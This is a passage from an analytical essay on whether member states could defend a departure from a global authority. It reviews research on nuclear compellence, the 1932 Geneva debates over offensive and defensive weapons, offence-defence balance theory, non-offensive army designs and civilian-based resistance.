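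In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. They test the claim at greater length in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states backed a demand on another with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their target had none did worse, at 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in the remaining cases. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers, and the size of the arsenal made no difference either.

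There are three proposed reasons why nuclear threats often fail to coerce other states. Nuclear weapons can destroy territory but are little use for seizing it. A state that used them to coerce another would face sanctions and isolation, and other states would rush to get the bomb. Finally, a state making demands rarely has its own survival at stake. Argentina ignored a demand from nuclear-armed Britain to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Iran did not give in to American threats over the embassy hostages it held from 1979.

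Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states might fail more often because they pick harder fights, and found that, by their measure, they pick easier ones. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of the demands by nuclear challengers and in 72 per cent of those by others. A model that jointly estimated the chance of a threat and its chance of success gave similar results. In a review summarised in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley thinks a deeper bias remains. Ambitious states and states in dangerous places are the most likely to build nuclear weapons, so a poor record may reflect their circumstances.

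Two other studies summarised by Downes and Glaser found nuclear weapons more useful in crises. Beardsley and Victor Asal examined 79 pairs of states in 36 crises that involved at least one nuclear power. A state was more likely to prevail when it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when both had them. Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs in 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win.

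The studies differ partly because they count different things. Beardsley and Asal drew their cases from a database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of its observations contain no coercive threat. They also object to research that treats the 1991 Gulf War as successful coercion, since Iraq rejected the American ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. But a departing member would be no better off losing a war than giving in to a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure helps in judging whether threats alone would bring the member back. Beardsley and Asal's comes closer to measuring whether the authority would eventually get its way, though nuclear states may win crises because they also have large conventional forces.

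According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig also found it hard to believe that conventional strength, like nuclear weapons, seems not to affect whether threats succeed in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that theories of bargaining predict this. The blog's author accepts the reply but thinks it undermines their conclusion, because the success rate of threats may then be a poor measure of what nuclear weapons are worth. A stronger state may demand more, and so fail as often as a weaker one that asks for little.

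Downes and Glaser point out that most cases in all these studies involved no nuclear threat. They found only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, and judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides gained something, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. A success rate of 30 per cent from ten cases is a very rough guide. But an authority might still try a threat that usually fails, because making a threat takes far fewer resources than fighting a war.

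Of this evidence, only the years between 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949 resemble the world that an authority with a nuclear monopoly would create. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, a monopoly means only that the target had no nuclear weapons. Other countries often had them, and the challenger had to consider how they would react. A global authority would have no nuclear rival to fear and few outsiders to impose sanctions, and its inspectors would work to stop others from building a bomb. It might also see a wave of exits as a threat to its survival, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats can be credible in self-defence. Their results therefore probably overstate how safe a member would be under a true monopoly.

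Strong conventional defences could make a nuclear threat more likely. Downes and Glaser expect such threats when the state making them has a lot at stake and a nuclear advantage, is little constrained by norms against nuclear use, and lacks the conventional forces to get what it wants. Good territorial defence would create that last condition by stopping the authority from occupying the capital, which it could otherwise do instead of threatening to destroy it.

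They also expect a threat to be more likely when the state making it cares more about the outcome than its target does, and a people fighting for independence may care at least as much as the authority. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, separate threats that take the target by surprise, as in Japan in 1945, from threats the target could have avoided by backing down earlier. In the second kind of crisis, the states that remain tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so the balance of weapons does not predict who gives way. Members would know about the authority's arsenal before they left, so those that left anyway would be among the most determined. But a count of failed threats would not include the members that never tried to leave, and there might be many of them.

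Carrying out the threat would destroy most of what the authority wanted to keep. In the model, bombing might reduce the member's own value from 100 to almost nothing. The authority would still get the 60 that comes from discouraging other exits, so it could gain from using the weapons if its losses from doing so were below 60. Those losses would depend mainly on whether officers obeyed the order and whether other members turned against the authority afterwards, and the member's army could do little to affect either.

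Conventional defence still has some value against a nuclear monopoly. The authority can reverse an undefended member's exit with a police operation, but if the member has conventional defences, the authority must let it go or make a nuclear threat that it may not want to carry out. Sechser and Fuhrmann find that leaders seldom even raise the possibility of nuclear use. Members would be relying on the authority's reluctance, though, and a tyranny may be less reluctant.

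A ban on nuclear weapons would be better for members, provided nobody could rebuild them quickly. But Schelling, quoted in First Things (2009), expected former nuclear powers to keep plans for rapid rearmament, so that in a crisis "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies, and that the major powers would have agreed on a swift conventional response to any violation. The first point is encouraging for a member with a large, dispersed army, but a force that can respond swiftly to a violation might also be able to reverse an exit.

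### Where the authority keeps its troops

If the authority cannot rely on nuclear threats, it needs troops that can reach a departing member. *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (Schelling, *International Organization*, 1963) examines the relation between an international force and disarmed industrial powers. Schelling did not expect to find an ideal strategy for such a force, since finding one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union was hard enough. He left open who would command it, and even allowed for a distrustful political body that made its generals take turns on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

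*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* reports that Schelling thought the force would need a strategy unless it was purely ceremonial. Its purposes and missions would have to shape its organisation and doctrine, and choosing those purposes and missions would become a central concern of world politics. Members that wanted to be able to leave would have a strong interest in that choice. They could try to limit the authority to the aircraft and small raiding units it needs to destroy weapons sites, and treat any build-up of troops for an occupation as a warning.

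A global authority might find it difficult to plan openly for suppressing an exit. Schelling noted that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for certain contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. Planning to invade a member whose own officers served on the authority's staff would be at least as awkward. The authority might end up unprepared, which would help a departing member, or plan in secret, which would give members less warning.

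*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* considers Schelling's idea of basing the force inside the large industrial countries far more practical than Clark and Sohn's plan to base it on islands, because a force meant to be supreme would be too central to world affairs to be kept at the margins. The choice matters greatly to a member trying to leave, because territorial defence works best against troops who have to cross a border or a beach. A garrison already near the capital could seize ministries and airports within hours, so stationing the force inside member countries would raise *p* and lower *C*.

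A garrison is also vulnerable, because the host country could surround it, cut off its supplies and perhaps capture its weapons. Lincoln Bloomfield, who edited the special issue, listed command and location among the "possibly decisive issues" in his *Foreword*, because they affect whether one nation could take control of the force. If the garrison held nuclear weapons, a departing member might acquire a bomb without building one. Even a small garrison could turn a peaceful exit into a war, since the authority would have to withdraw it, rescue it or let it surrender. The American Civil War began in 1861 with a Confederate attack on Fort Sumter, a federal post in a state that had declared independence.

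Island bases would avoid some of these dangers, but troops there would take longer to reach a secret bomb factory. The authority could instead keep inspectors and small guard units inside member countries and its main force outside them. It could then secure a single site quickly, but would still have to fight its way in to occupy the country.

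## Can weapons be sorted into offensive and defensive?

A member that can keep out the authority's main force may also be able to overrun a neighbour. An agreement could reduce that danger by letting members keep defensive weapons and abolishing offensive ones, if negotiators could tell the two apart. Governments tried hardest to apply this offence-defence distinction at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932. Fifty-nine delegations attended, according to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which belonged to the League of Nations.

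### Qualitative disarmament

The idea came to the conference from Lord Robert Cecil, a British statesman who had helped found the League, and Basil Liddell Hart, a military writer who advised him. Most arms agreements limit how many weapons each state may have. Cecil and Liddell Hart favoured "qualitative disarmament", which would abolish the types of weapon that help attackers more than defenders. In the First World War, trenches, barbed wire and machine guns had stopped most infantry attacks, and armies had turned to heavy guns and tanks to break through. If every state gave up its heavy guns and tanks, a country might hold its border against a much larger neighbour.

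The victors of 1918 had already applied a rough version of this distinction to Germany. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and German delegates at Geneva argued that the treaty had therefore settled which weapons were offensive.

The American delegate Hugh Gibson opened with a similar list, according to ibiblio's *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, which reproduces a State Department account. He wanted to abolish submarines and specially restrict tanks and heavy mobile guns, which he considered especially suited to attack. In May 1933, President Roosevelt told 54 governments that if they gave up every weapon that makes a successful attack possible, their defences would automatically become impregnable.

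On 22 April 1932, the conference asked its specialist commissions to select the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

### What the commissions decided

The naval commission could not agree on an answer. Its report, in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), concludes that nearly all naval weapons are both offensive and defensive, and that their character varies with each country's circumstances. The commission tried the easier question of which weapons would most help an attacking state win quickly. Delegations still disagreed, so the report is largely a series of their separate statements.

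The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia called battleships the "essential backbone" of defence for countries with long coasts or distant trade. Italy called them offensive. Seventeen other delegations thought battleships became offensive above a certain size, though many disagreed on the size. Germany suggested 10,000 tons, its own limit under the Treaty of Versailles. France suggested whatever tonnage a ship needed to survive current methods of attack, which would have let the limit rise as torpedoes and bombs improved.

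Even the countries that wanted to abolish submarines disagreed about whether they were offensive. The Americans classed them as offensive because they thought them ideal for a surprise attack on a fleet. The British denied that they were specifically offensive, but classed them as a danger to civilians because a submarine has no room for the crew of a merchant ship it sinks. France and several smaller naval powers considered submarines the best defence for a weak navy. Italy and China thought submarines were defensive as long as other states had battleships, but would become offensive if battleships disappeared.

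The land commission made more progress with artillery. It agreed unanimously that the mobile guns most threatening to national defence were those able to destroy permanent fortifications, which meant a calibre of about 250 millimetres or more. But it did not agree on the smaller guns that armies mostly used. Different groups wanted to draw the line at about 100, 155 or 220 millimetres, while others thought guns in this range were more necessary to defence than threatening to it.

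One large group wanted to class all tanks as offensive because they make surprise attacks easier. A second group would have included only tanks above 20 to 25 tons. France held that no tank under 70 tons could threaten a modern fort, and its own heaviest model, the Char 2C, weighed about 69. But the French also made a serious military argument that a defender's tanks may do more damage in a counter-attack than an invader's tanks do against a prepared line, because attacking troops have left their own prepared positions and find it hard to bring anti-tank weapons with them. A very heavy tank might even be the most defensive kind, since it could serve as a mobile fort but could not easily travel far.

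The air commission rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German proposal to class all military aircraft as offensive. It agreed that bombing gravely threatened civilians but could not define a bomber, because several important countries used the same aeroplanes for bombing and scouting. Banning military aircraft would not have removed the danger, because the heaviest civil aircraft of the time could carry about 27 tonnes, compared with 15 for the heaviest military ones.

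Seven delegations, including those of Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland, proposed two limits instead of one. Almost every aeroplane with an unladen weight above about 1,500 kilograms would count as offensive. An aeroplane would not count as offensive if it weighed less than 600 kilograms and stayed below set limits on engine power and wing area. The delegations admitted that no simple rule could sort the aeroplanes in between. France also proposed two limits, and would have let states keep aircraft in the middle range only if they promised to put them at the League's disposal against an aggressor. A global authority could set the same condition for weapons it can't classify. But the pledge would do little to restrain a member that was leaving, because that member would already have the weapons.

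### Whose weapons were defensive?

Delegations usually found that the weapons they relied on were defensive and that their rivals' weapons were not.

| Weapon | Delegations that thought it defensive, or not specifically offensive | Delegations that thought it offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Australia, Britain, Japan, United States | Italy; 17 others above a certain size |
| Aircraft carriers | Britain and France, depending on the aircraft carried; United States | Germany, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union and 12 others |
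| Submarines | Britain, France, Japan, Poland and others | United States, Brazil, Soviet Union; several others if large |
| Tanks | France, below 70 tons; Britain, below 20 tons | Germany, Soviet Union, United States |
| River gunboats | Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia | Hungary, Germany, Italy, Soviet Union, above 250 tons |
| Frontier forts | Belgium, France; Italy, if both neighbours had them | Germany, Afghanistan |

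The role of self-interest is less obvious in some entries. Japan called aircraft carriers offensive even though it had them, but it may have feared American carriers more than it valued its own. The United States wanted to abolish submarines even though it had them, but it also had one of the two largest battle fleets and so had good reason to dislike a cheap weapon that could sink battleships.

The dispute over forts is the most troubling for a plan based on territorial defence. Belgium argued that every fort is defensive because it cannot move, and that a state preparing to attack would spend its money on a field army instead. Afghanistan replied that a fort beside an undefended country is a threat, because troops can gather behind it for a sudden attack. Spain thought that forts were defensive in themselves but noted that they let a state guard one stretch of frontier with fewer men and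 send the rest elsewhere.

These arguments could all be sincere. Hungary had no air force or anti-aircraft guns, and its capital and industry lay close to the frontier, so almost any aeroplane could do it terrible harm. Even a light aircraft that posed little threat to a large country was an offensive weapon against Hungary. The title of Boggs's *Attempts to Define and Limit “Aggressive” Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy* (1941) has "aggressive" in quotation marks, and after Geneva it was hard to use the word without qualification.

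The specialists agreed more easily when they judged weapons by their cruelty or danger to civilians than when they tried to separate attack from defence. A special committee recommended banning poison gas, germ weapons and flame-throwers. It unanimously condemned flame-throwers for causing needless suffering, though most of its members also thought them offensive. The naval commission agreed that contact mines in the open sea endangered civilians, whoever had laid them. However, bans on these grounds would not stop an army from conquering its neighbour with ordinary weapons.

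### The Hoover plan

On 22 June 1932, President Hoover tried to end the technical debate with a plan to cut the world's arms by nearly a third. To strengthen defence relative to attack, his proposal, included in full in the League of Nations documents, would have abolished all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns but allowed unlimited fixed fortifications.

Hoover also divided each army into a police component, for keeping order at home, and a defence component, for resisting foreign attack. He based the size of the police component on the peace treaties. Versailles allowed Germany 100,000 soldiers for a population of about 65 million, or one for every 650 people. At that rate, a country of 39 million would have a police component of 60,000. If its army had 360,000 men, the other 300,000 would be its defence component. Hoover would have cut only the defence component, by a third, which would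 have left an army of 260,000. A country with the same population and an army of 60,000 or fewer would not have had to cut any soldiers.

The true allowance would have been somewhat higher, because Hoover wanted to use an average for Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, and the treaties had allowed the three smaller countries more soldiers per head. Colonial powers would also have received an extra allowance.

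Even at the German rate, the formula would not have cut the American army. The United States had about 123 million people, which gives a police component of 189,000, and its army numbered only about 135,000. Davies (2004) points out in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* that the cuts fell mainly on countries with large defence components, such as France.

Hoover used the two components to count soldiers, not to divide them into separate forces. A member with 130 million people would have a police component of 200,000, and the formula would not stop it from sending those soldiers into a small neighbouring country. The formula would also spare from cuts the soldiers a government can use against its own people, while cutting those it needs against an invader. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants members to be able to leave in order to protect liberty.

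Britain welcomed Hoover's principle but wanted to abolish only tanks above 20 tons. It argued that its small volunteer army would have to recruit more soldiers if it gave up light tanks. A small or ageing member of a global authority could make the same argument for keeping armed drones.

In November 1932, the French war minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, proposed a plan closer to the division of powers that members would need in order to leave. In Davies's account, each continental European state would have kept a militia without offensive weapons. International forces could have used those weapons, which would have stayed in their country of origin under an international commission. French generals protested that the plan would leave France defenceless. A host government could also have seized the stored weapons, just as it could seize a garrison's.

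### Why the conference collapsed

The conference might have survived its failure to classify weapons. In March 1933, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed limits of 16 tons for tanks and about four inches in calibre for mobile guns. Delegates could bargain over these figures without agreeing on what makes a tank offensive.

The deeper dispute was between Germany's demand for equal rights and France's demand for security. Germany walked out in July 1932 because the conference had not recognised its equality, and returned after Britain, France and the United States accepted equality in principle that December. Hitler became chancellor the next month. France then asked for a four-year trial of inspection before it reduced its own arms, and Britain and the United States agreed. Germany rejected the trial and left for good on 14 October 1933. According to ibiblio, the American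 consul general in Berlin reported a month later that Germany really wanted time to rearm. The conference adjourned in June 1934.

Historians disagree about how much France contributed to the failure. Major-General Arthur Temperley, who attended with the British delegation, thought France deserved a fair share of the blame. The French historian Maurice Vaïsse defended France's caution, because Germany had invaded it twice since 1870 and the British and American guarantees promised in 1919 had never taken effect. Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching blame Britain more than earlier writers did, partly because it refused any new security guarantee in Europe and insisted on keeping the right to bomb for "police" purposes.

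Davies goes further and argues that France conceded more than any other great power. By September 1933, it had dropped its demand for British and American guarantees and agreed to destroy its heavy weapons after the trial period. He makes a good case that France was not simply obstructive. But a country that opens with very large demands has more to give up, so the size of its concessions is a doubtful measure of its share of the blame. Davies acknowledges that France's concessions may have come too late.

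A member of a global authority would face a worse version of France's problem. France feared that if it gave up its heavy guns and Germany cheated, nobody would come to help. A member would be giving up its heavy guns at the request of the body it might later have to resist.

### When does the distinction matter?

The American political scientist Robert Jervis revived the question in 1978 in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, even if none of them wants war. Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, known as the offence-defence balance, and on whether states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Together, these two variables give four possible worlds.

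| | Postures look alike | Postures look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world: states must arm in ways that threaten others, and gain by striking first | Aggression is tempting, but preparations for it give peaceful states a warning |
| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm one another, but each can be safe at moderate cost | The safest world: states can protect themselves and show that they mean no harm |

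A global authority with armed members would work best in the last of these worlds. But the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons matters less if defence has the advantage over attack, since a member's neighbours could protect themselves even if they misread its intentions. The Geneva conference failed to establish a clear distinction, so much depends on whether defence has that advantage.

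In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy showed that scholars disagreed about what the balance between offence and defence was. Some judged it by how easily armies could conquer territory, and others by the features of weapons, the resources an attacker needed or the advantage of striking first. These criteria can give opposite answers. Nuclear weapons can make a country almost impossible to conquer, which favours defence, but they may also give an advantage to whoever fires first. Levy thought the concept was too vague to be useful until scholars separated its meanings. The same confusion now affects arguments about cyber operations.

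In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance more clearly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a member spends $20 billion on defence and the authority would need $60 billion of forces to conquer it, the ratio is three. Glaser and Kaufmann include geography, nationalism and the size of forces as well as technology, and assume that both sides use their forces well.

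Whether a member can resist the authority without being able to conquer a neighbour depends on how much each of them spends, as well as on the ratio. Suppose the authority could put $90 billion of forces into the war, and a small neighbour spends $4 billion. At a ratio of three, the member would need to spend more than $30 billion to hold off the authority, but conquering the neighbour would take only $12 billion. At a ratio of five, the member would need to spend more than $18 billion, and conquering the neighbour would take $20 billion. The member could then spend $19 billion, which would be enough to hold off the authority but too little to conquer the neighbour.

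More generally, let *k* be the ratio, *A* the authority's available forces and *N* the neighbour's. For a member to be safe from the authority but unable to conquer its neighbour, *k*² must be greater than *A*/*N*. With the figures above, *k* must be more than about 4.7. If the neighbour spent only $1 billion, *k* would have to be about 9.5, which is a very large advantage to expect from defence.

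This model assumes that all forces can attack as well as they can defend, so it shows what happens when weapons cannot be sorted into offensive and defensive at all. If the member spent much of its budget on things that cannot cross a border, such as bunkers and coastal minefields, a lower ratio would be enough. The authority could also help defend the neighbour, though perhaps not while it was fighting the member.

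### How armies use their weapons

Two objections suggest that nobody could calculate *k* reliably from a list of weapons. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), the political scientist Keir Lieber examined railways, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found little support for the usual rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 seemed to show that tanks make attack easy, but France and its allies had more tanks. The German army had concentrated its tanks and used them more skilfully.

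Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that results on the battlefield depend above all on how well armies use cover, spread out, combine different arms and keep reserves. In March 1918, German infantry and artillery broke through the British trenches with hardly any tanks, although the technology of the time supposedly favoured defence. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and control of the air, and German troops defending in depth stopped them.

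If Biddle is right, an inspector who counts tanks may learn little about whether a member could conquer its neighbour. The member could also become much harder to invade without new weapons, by training its troops well and preparing positions far behind the border. But many of the skills that help an army defend also help it attack. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem in theory by assuming that both sides fight well, but a government deciding whether to leave has to judge how well its own soldiers would fight.

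Weapons still matter despite both objections. An army without aircraft, ships or long-range vehicles cannot conquer a country across the sea, however skilful it is. But the objections do count against a treaty that relies on fine distinctions, such as the one between a 19-ton tank and a 21-ton tank.

### Shields that help an attacker

A weapon that can only protect may still help an attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which forbade each of them to build a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles and at first allowed each only two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. By most ordinary standards, an interceptor is as defensive as a weapon can be, because it destroys incoming missiles and cannot take territory or bomb a city.

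Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one also has interceptors that can stop 90. If its rival strikes first with everything, 910 warheads get through, so the interceptors make almost no difference. But if the country with interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and only ten of those get through. The interceptors are therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked, and the rival can restore its deterrent only by building more missiles. Real interceptors and first strikes are far less predictable than this, but a government that fears the worst may plan on similar figures. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against smaller states' missiles.

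The shield is dangerous in this example because its owner also has 1,000 warheads. A member with no nuclear weapons or long-range missiles could build the same interceptors without threatening anyone's ability to retaliate. The same is true of conventional forces. Jervis notes that Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which kept Israeli aircraft away from the advancing troops. Those missiles would have been much less threatening in a country with no army able to advance.

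### Terrain, numbers and the rest of the arsenal

Some weapons are still far more useful for defence than for attack. Experts preparing for the Geneva conference agreed unanimously that a state could use fixed obstacles and shelters only to defend its own territory. An army cannot capture a foreign city with a coastal minefield or a concrete bunker. Either can free troops to fight elsewhere, but a treaty can limit those troops separately. Later agreements in Europe set ceilings on tanks, guns and aircraft without classifying any of them as purely offensive.

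An agreement would have to take account of each member's location. A missile with a range of 150 kilometres can protect an isolated island from an invasion fleet without being able to reach another country's territory. The same missile on the shore of a strait 40 kilometres wide can close a neighbour's main port. In 1932, Bolivia objected to common limits on aircraft partly because aeroplanes perform differently at its average altitude of about 4,000 metres.

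Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive can also depend on how many a state has. The air commission warned that even low-powered aircraft could be very effective against cities if a state had enough of them. A few hundred short-range drones might help a member defend its border, while a hundred thousand might let it overwhelm a neighbour's air defences. A treaty that restricted drones only by type would permit both forces.

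The limits would also have to cover the authority's forces, as Italy and China's answer about submarines implies. A member that needs anti-ship missiles because the authority has a large fleet might not need them if the authority gave up its landing ships. If only the members' weapons were negotiable, the authority could enlarge its fleet and then treat every request for more missiles as evidence of aggressive intent.

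## Can whole armed forces be built for defence only?

The delegates at Geneva in 1932 tried to sort weapons one type at a time. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in West Germany and Denmark tried to design a whole army that could stop an invasion but not carry one out. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Møller calls this non-offensive defence. In *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defensive Security Humanitarian Intervention and Peace Operations* (1996), he defines it as a military posture and strategy with enough defensive strength but no significant offensive strength.

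Møller accepts that there is no such thing as a defensive weapon, but he denies that the difference between offence and defence is therefore just a matter of opinion. An invading army needs tanks, mobile air defences, bridging equipment and a long line of fuel trucks, and it may be unable to invade if it lacks any one of them. Experts who cannot agree whether a tank is offensive may still agree that one army is better suited than another to crossing a particular border. As with single weapons, whether a force is offensive depends on geography. Tank divisions were the main danger in Cold War Germany, but they matter much less to an island country such as Japan.

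According to Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, the Danish sociologist Anders Boserup argued that stability depends less on equal forces than on both sides being stronger in defence than in attack. Suppose two countries each fight with a strength of 100 at home and 40 abroad. Neither can conquer the other. If one doubles its army, it has 80 abroad, which is still too little. If it triples it, it has 120, and its neighbour is in danger. Defensive design therefore lets countries of different sizes live safely side by side, as long as the difference is not too large.

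### A web of infantry

In 1976, the West German peace researcher Horst Afheldt proposed replacing tank divisions with small teams of infantry scattered across the whole country. Each team would know its own patch of ground and attack invaders there with guided missiles. A surprise attack would have no large bases or columns to destroy. *After Conventional Cuts*, a study by Conetta and Knight (1990), places the scheme among those that left out mobile armoured units and relied heavily on advanced weapons. Afheldt added some armour in a 1983 version.

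Scattered troops have trouble stopping an enemy who concentrates his forces in one place. Boserup's answer was to keep the troops scattered but concentrate their fire. In an interview with Spencer and Johansen (*Nonprovocative Defence*, 1985), he described infantry and missiles spread over the whole country. The missiles could hit armour or aircraft about 100 kilometres away, so many of them could be fired at the same point from their existing positions. They could also reach across the border, but Boserup did not think this threatened invasion, because unarmoured infantry could not follow them into enemy territory.

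The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, made up of soldiers, scientists and politicians, produced a more detailed design for West Germany. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes its "web" of 450 infantry battalions, about 300,000 men, who would fight from prepared positions behind minefields with mortars, automated anti-tank weapons and drones guided through fibre-optic cables. The "spider" was a mobile force of 200,000, including tank units, that would move through the web to block invaders and counter-attack.

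The web would supply the spider with fuel, ammunition, information and electronic cover. The spider would lose all of these outside West Germany, so its tanks would be much less useful in an invasion. This is cleverer than banning tanks, since it makes the same vehicle more capable at home than abroad, but it is also easier to undo. A government planning an attack could buy fuel trucks and mobile radios long before it bought another tank, and inspectors might not be alarmed.

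Critics argued that an attacker could blast a corridor through the web with artillery. Conetta and Knight estimated how much ammunition this would take. According to Soviet tables, 100 tons of shells would inflict about 3 per cent losses on an ordinary battalion spread over 7 square kilometres. A forward web battalion would cover 144 square kilometres. If losses fell in proportion to the area, 100 tons would cause only about 0.15 per cent losses, but Conetta and Knight cautiously assumed 0.7 per cent. The attacker would then need more than 7,000 tons to inflict 50 per cent losses on one battalion. A sector 12 kilometres wide and 36 deep, less than 1 per cent of the web, would contain three such battalions. Clearing it would use up most of a Soviet army's artillery ammunition.

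The figure of 0.7 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the attacker does not know where the teams are. Drones that can find individual soldiers would make the bombardment far more efficient. But the estimate still shows why dispersion is valuable to a member that expects the authority to have more guns and aircraft.

### Taking back lost ground

Grin and Unterseher admit that their army could not launch a counter-offensive into Warsaw Pact territory after stopping an attack. They thought this acceptable because a counter-offensive would risk nuclear retaliation. But in *Nonoffensive defense is overrated*, Stephen Flanagan of the American National Defense University questioned whether a defence that gives up retaliation could credibly deter an attack just by denying the attacker victory, since an attacker who failed could try again.

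The inability to counter-attack also matters inside the defender's own borders. The spider could strike an enemy who had pushed into the web, but if the enemy held the ground and destroyed the web there, the spider would have to attack entrenched troops without its supplies. Ukraine faced the problem of attacking entrenched troops in the summer of 2023, when it sent Western tanks and newly trained brigades against Russian lines in the south. Deep minefields, trenches and helicopters stopped most of the attacks, and Ukraine regained little land.

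Croatia recovered lost land, but only by building an army that could attack. In 1991, the Yugoslav army and Serb forces took more than a quarter of the country from its lightly armed defenders. Croatia captured heavy weapons from federal barracks, bought more abroad and retook most of the territory in two offensives in 1995. Well over 100,000 Serbs fled. Croatian troops also fought across the border in Bosnia that year. A member that lost land to the authority would have good reason to build a similar army, which would justifiably worry its neighbours.

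Møller sees the same difficulty for the United Nations, which would need offensive forces to drive an aggressor out of an occupied country. He proposes dividing the parts of an offensive force among several states, so that none could invade alone but together they could rescue a victim of aggression. One state might have ships and transport aircraft, another tanks and a third combat aircraft.

This arrangement would also help protect members that leave a global authority. If only three members had large landing ships, the authority could not invade an island country that had left unless at least one of the three helped. But those three could also refuse to help rescue a victim, and a group of members that held all the parts needed for an attack could launch one without the authority's permission. The arrangement works best if the parts belong to governments that are unlikely to conspire but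 will still cooperate in an emergency.

### Defence by refusing to cooperate

The American scholar Gene Sharp proposed a defence that cannot be used to attack another country. *Self-Reliant Defense Without Bankruptcy or War* (Sharp, 1992) describes civilian-based defence, in which a population is trained to make its country ungovernable for an occupier. Officials would refuse orders, workers would strike and citizens would try to win over the occupying soldiers. A small country can afford this more easily than a modern air force.

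Sharp thought that non-offensive military defence would keep most of the dangers of war. The fighting would take place in the defender's own country, and he compared it to guerrilla war with advanced weapons. To show how deadly such fighting can be, he cited Yugoslavia, which lost about 10.6 per cent of its population in the Second World War, though many died in fighting between rival partisans. He also pointed out that an army strong enough to resist invaders can carry out a coup.

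The cases that Sharp calls prototypes ended very differently. In 1923, Germans in the Ruhr refused to mine coal or run trains for the French and Belgian troops who had occupied the region to collect reparations. The German government printed money to pay the strikers, which made inflation much worse, and called off the resistance after eight months. The troops left in 1925, after a new agreement on reparations. In 1968, Czechs and Slovaks resisted the Soviet invasion with secret radio broadcasts and altered road signs. They delayed the removal of their reformist leader, Alexander Dubček, until the following April, but the reforms failed. In August 1991, mass defiance and soldiers' reluctance to shoot helped defeat a coup in Moscow in three days.

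Larger studies of nonviolent resistance seem more encouraging. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 565 that had ended by 2019, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth attributes the difference mainly to the size of nonviolent campaigns, because large and varied movements are better at persuading soldiers, officials and businesses to stop supporting a regime. Both success rates have fallen since 2010, to less than 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent for violent ones.

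These totals are a poor guide to exit, because most of the campaigns tried to change a government. Campaigns for secession are the most relevant, and they had the least success. In an earlier book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that no nonviolent campaign for secession had succeeded and that only four of 41 violent ones had. The nonviolent figure depends on what counts as secession, since Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the Soviet Union in 1990 and 1991 largely by nonviolent means.

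Civilian resistance is strongest against an occupier who needs the population's work. A long strike would hurt an authority that wanted a member's taxes or factories, as it hurt the French in the Ruhr, but might have little effect on one that only wanted to close a port or make an example of the member. The resisters would also have to win over soldiers who might come from another continent and not speak their language. And no outside government could put pressure on the authority.

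Lithuania's defence ministry sponsored a conference on Sharp's ideas in Vilnius in 1992, and the country later joined NATO. RAND's *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States* concludes that allied military intervention would be crucial to freeing an occupied Baltic state, though civilians could make occupation harder and weaken the occupier's control. It would be reckless for members to rely on civilian resistance alone, but they could sensibly plan it alongside armed defence, because a territorial army has to work with the population anyway.

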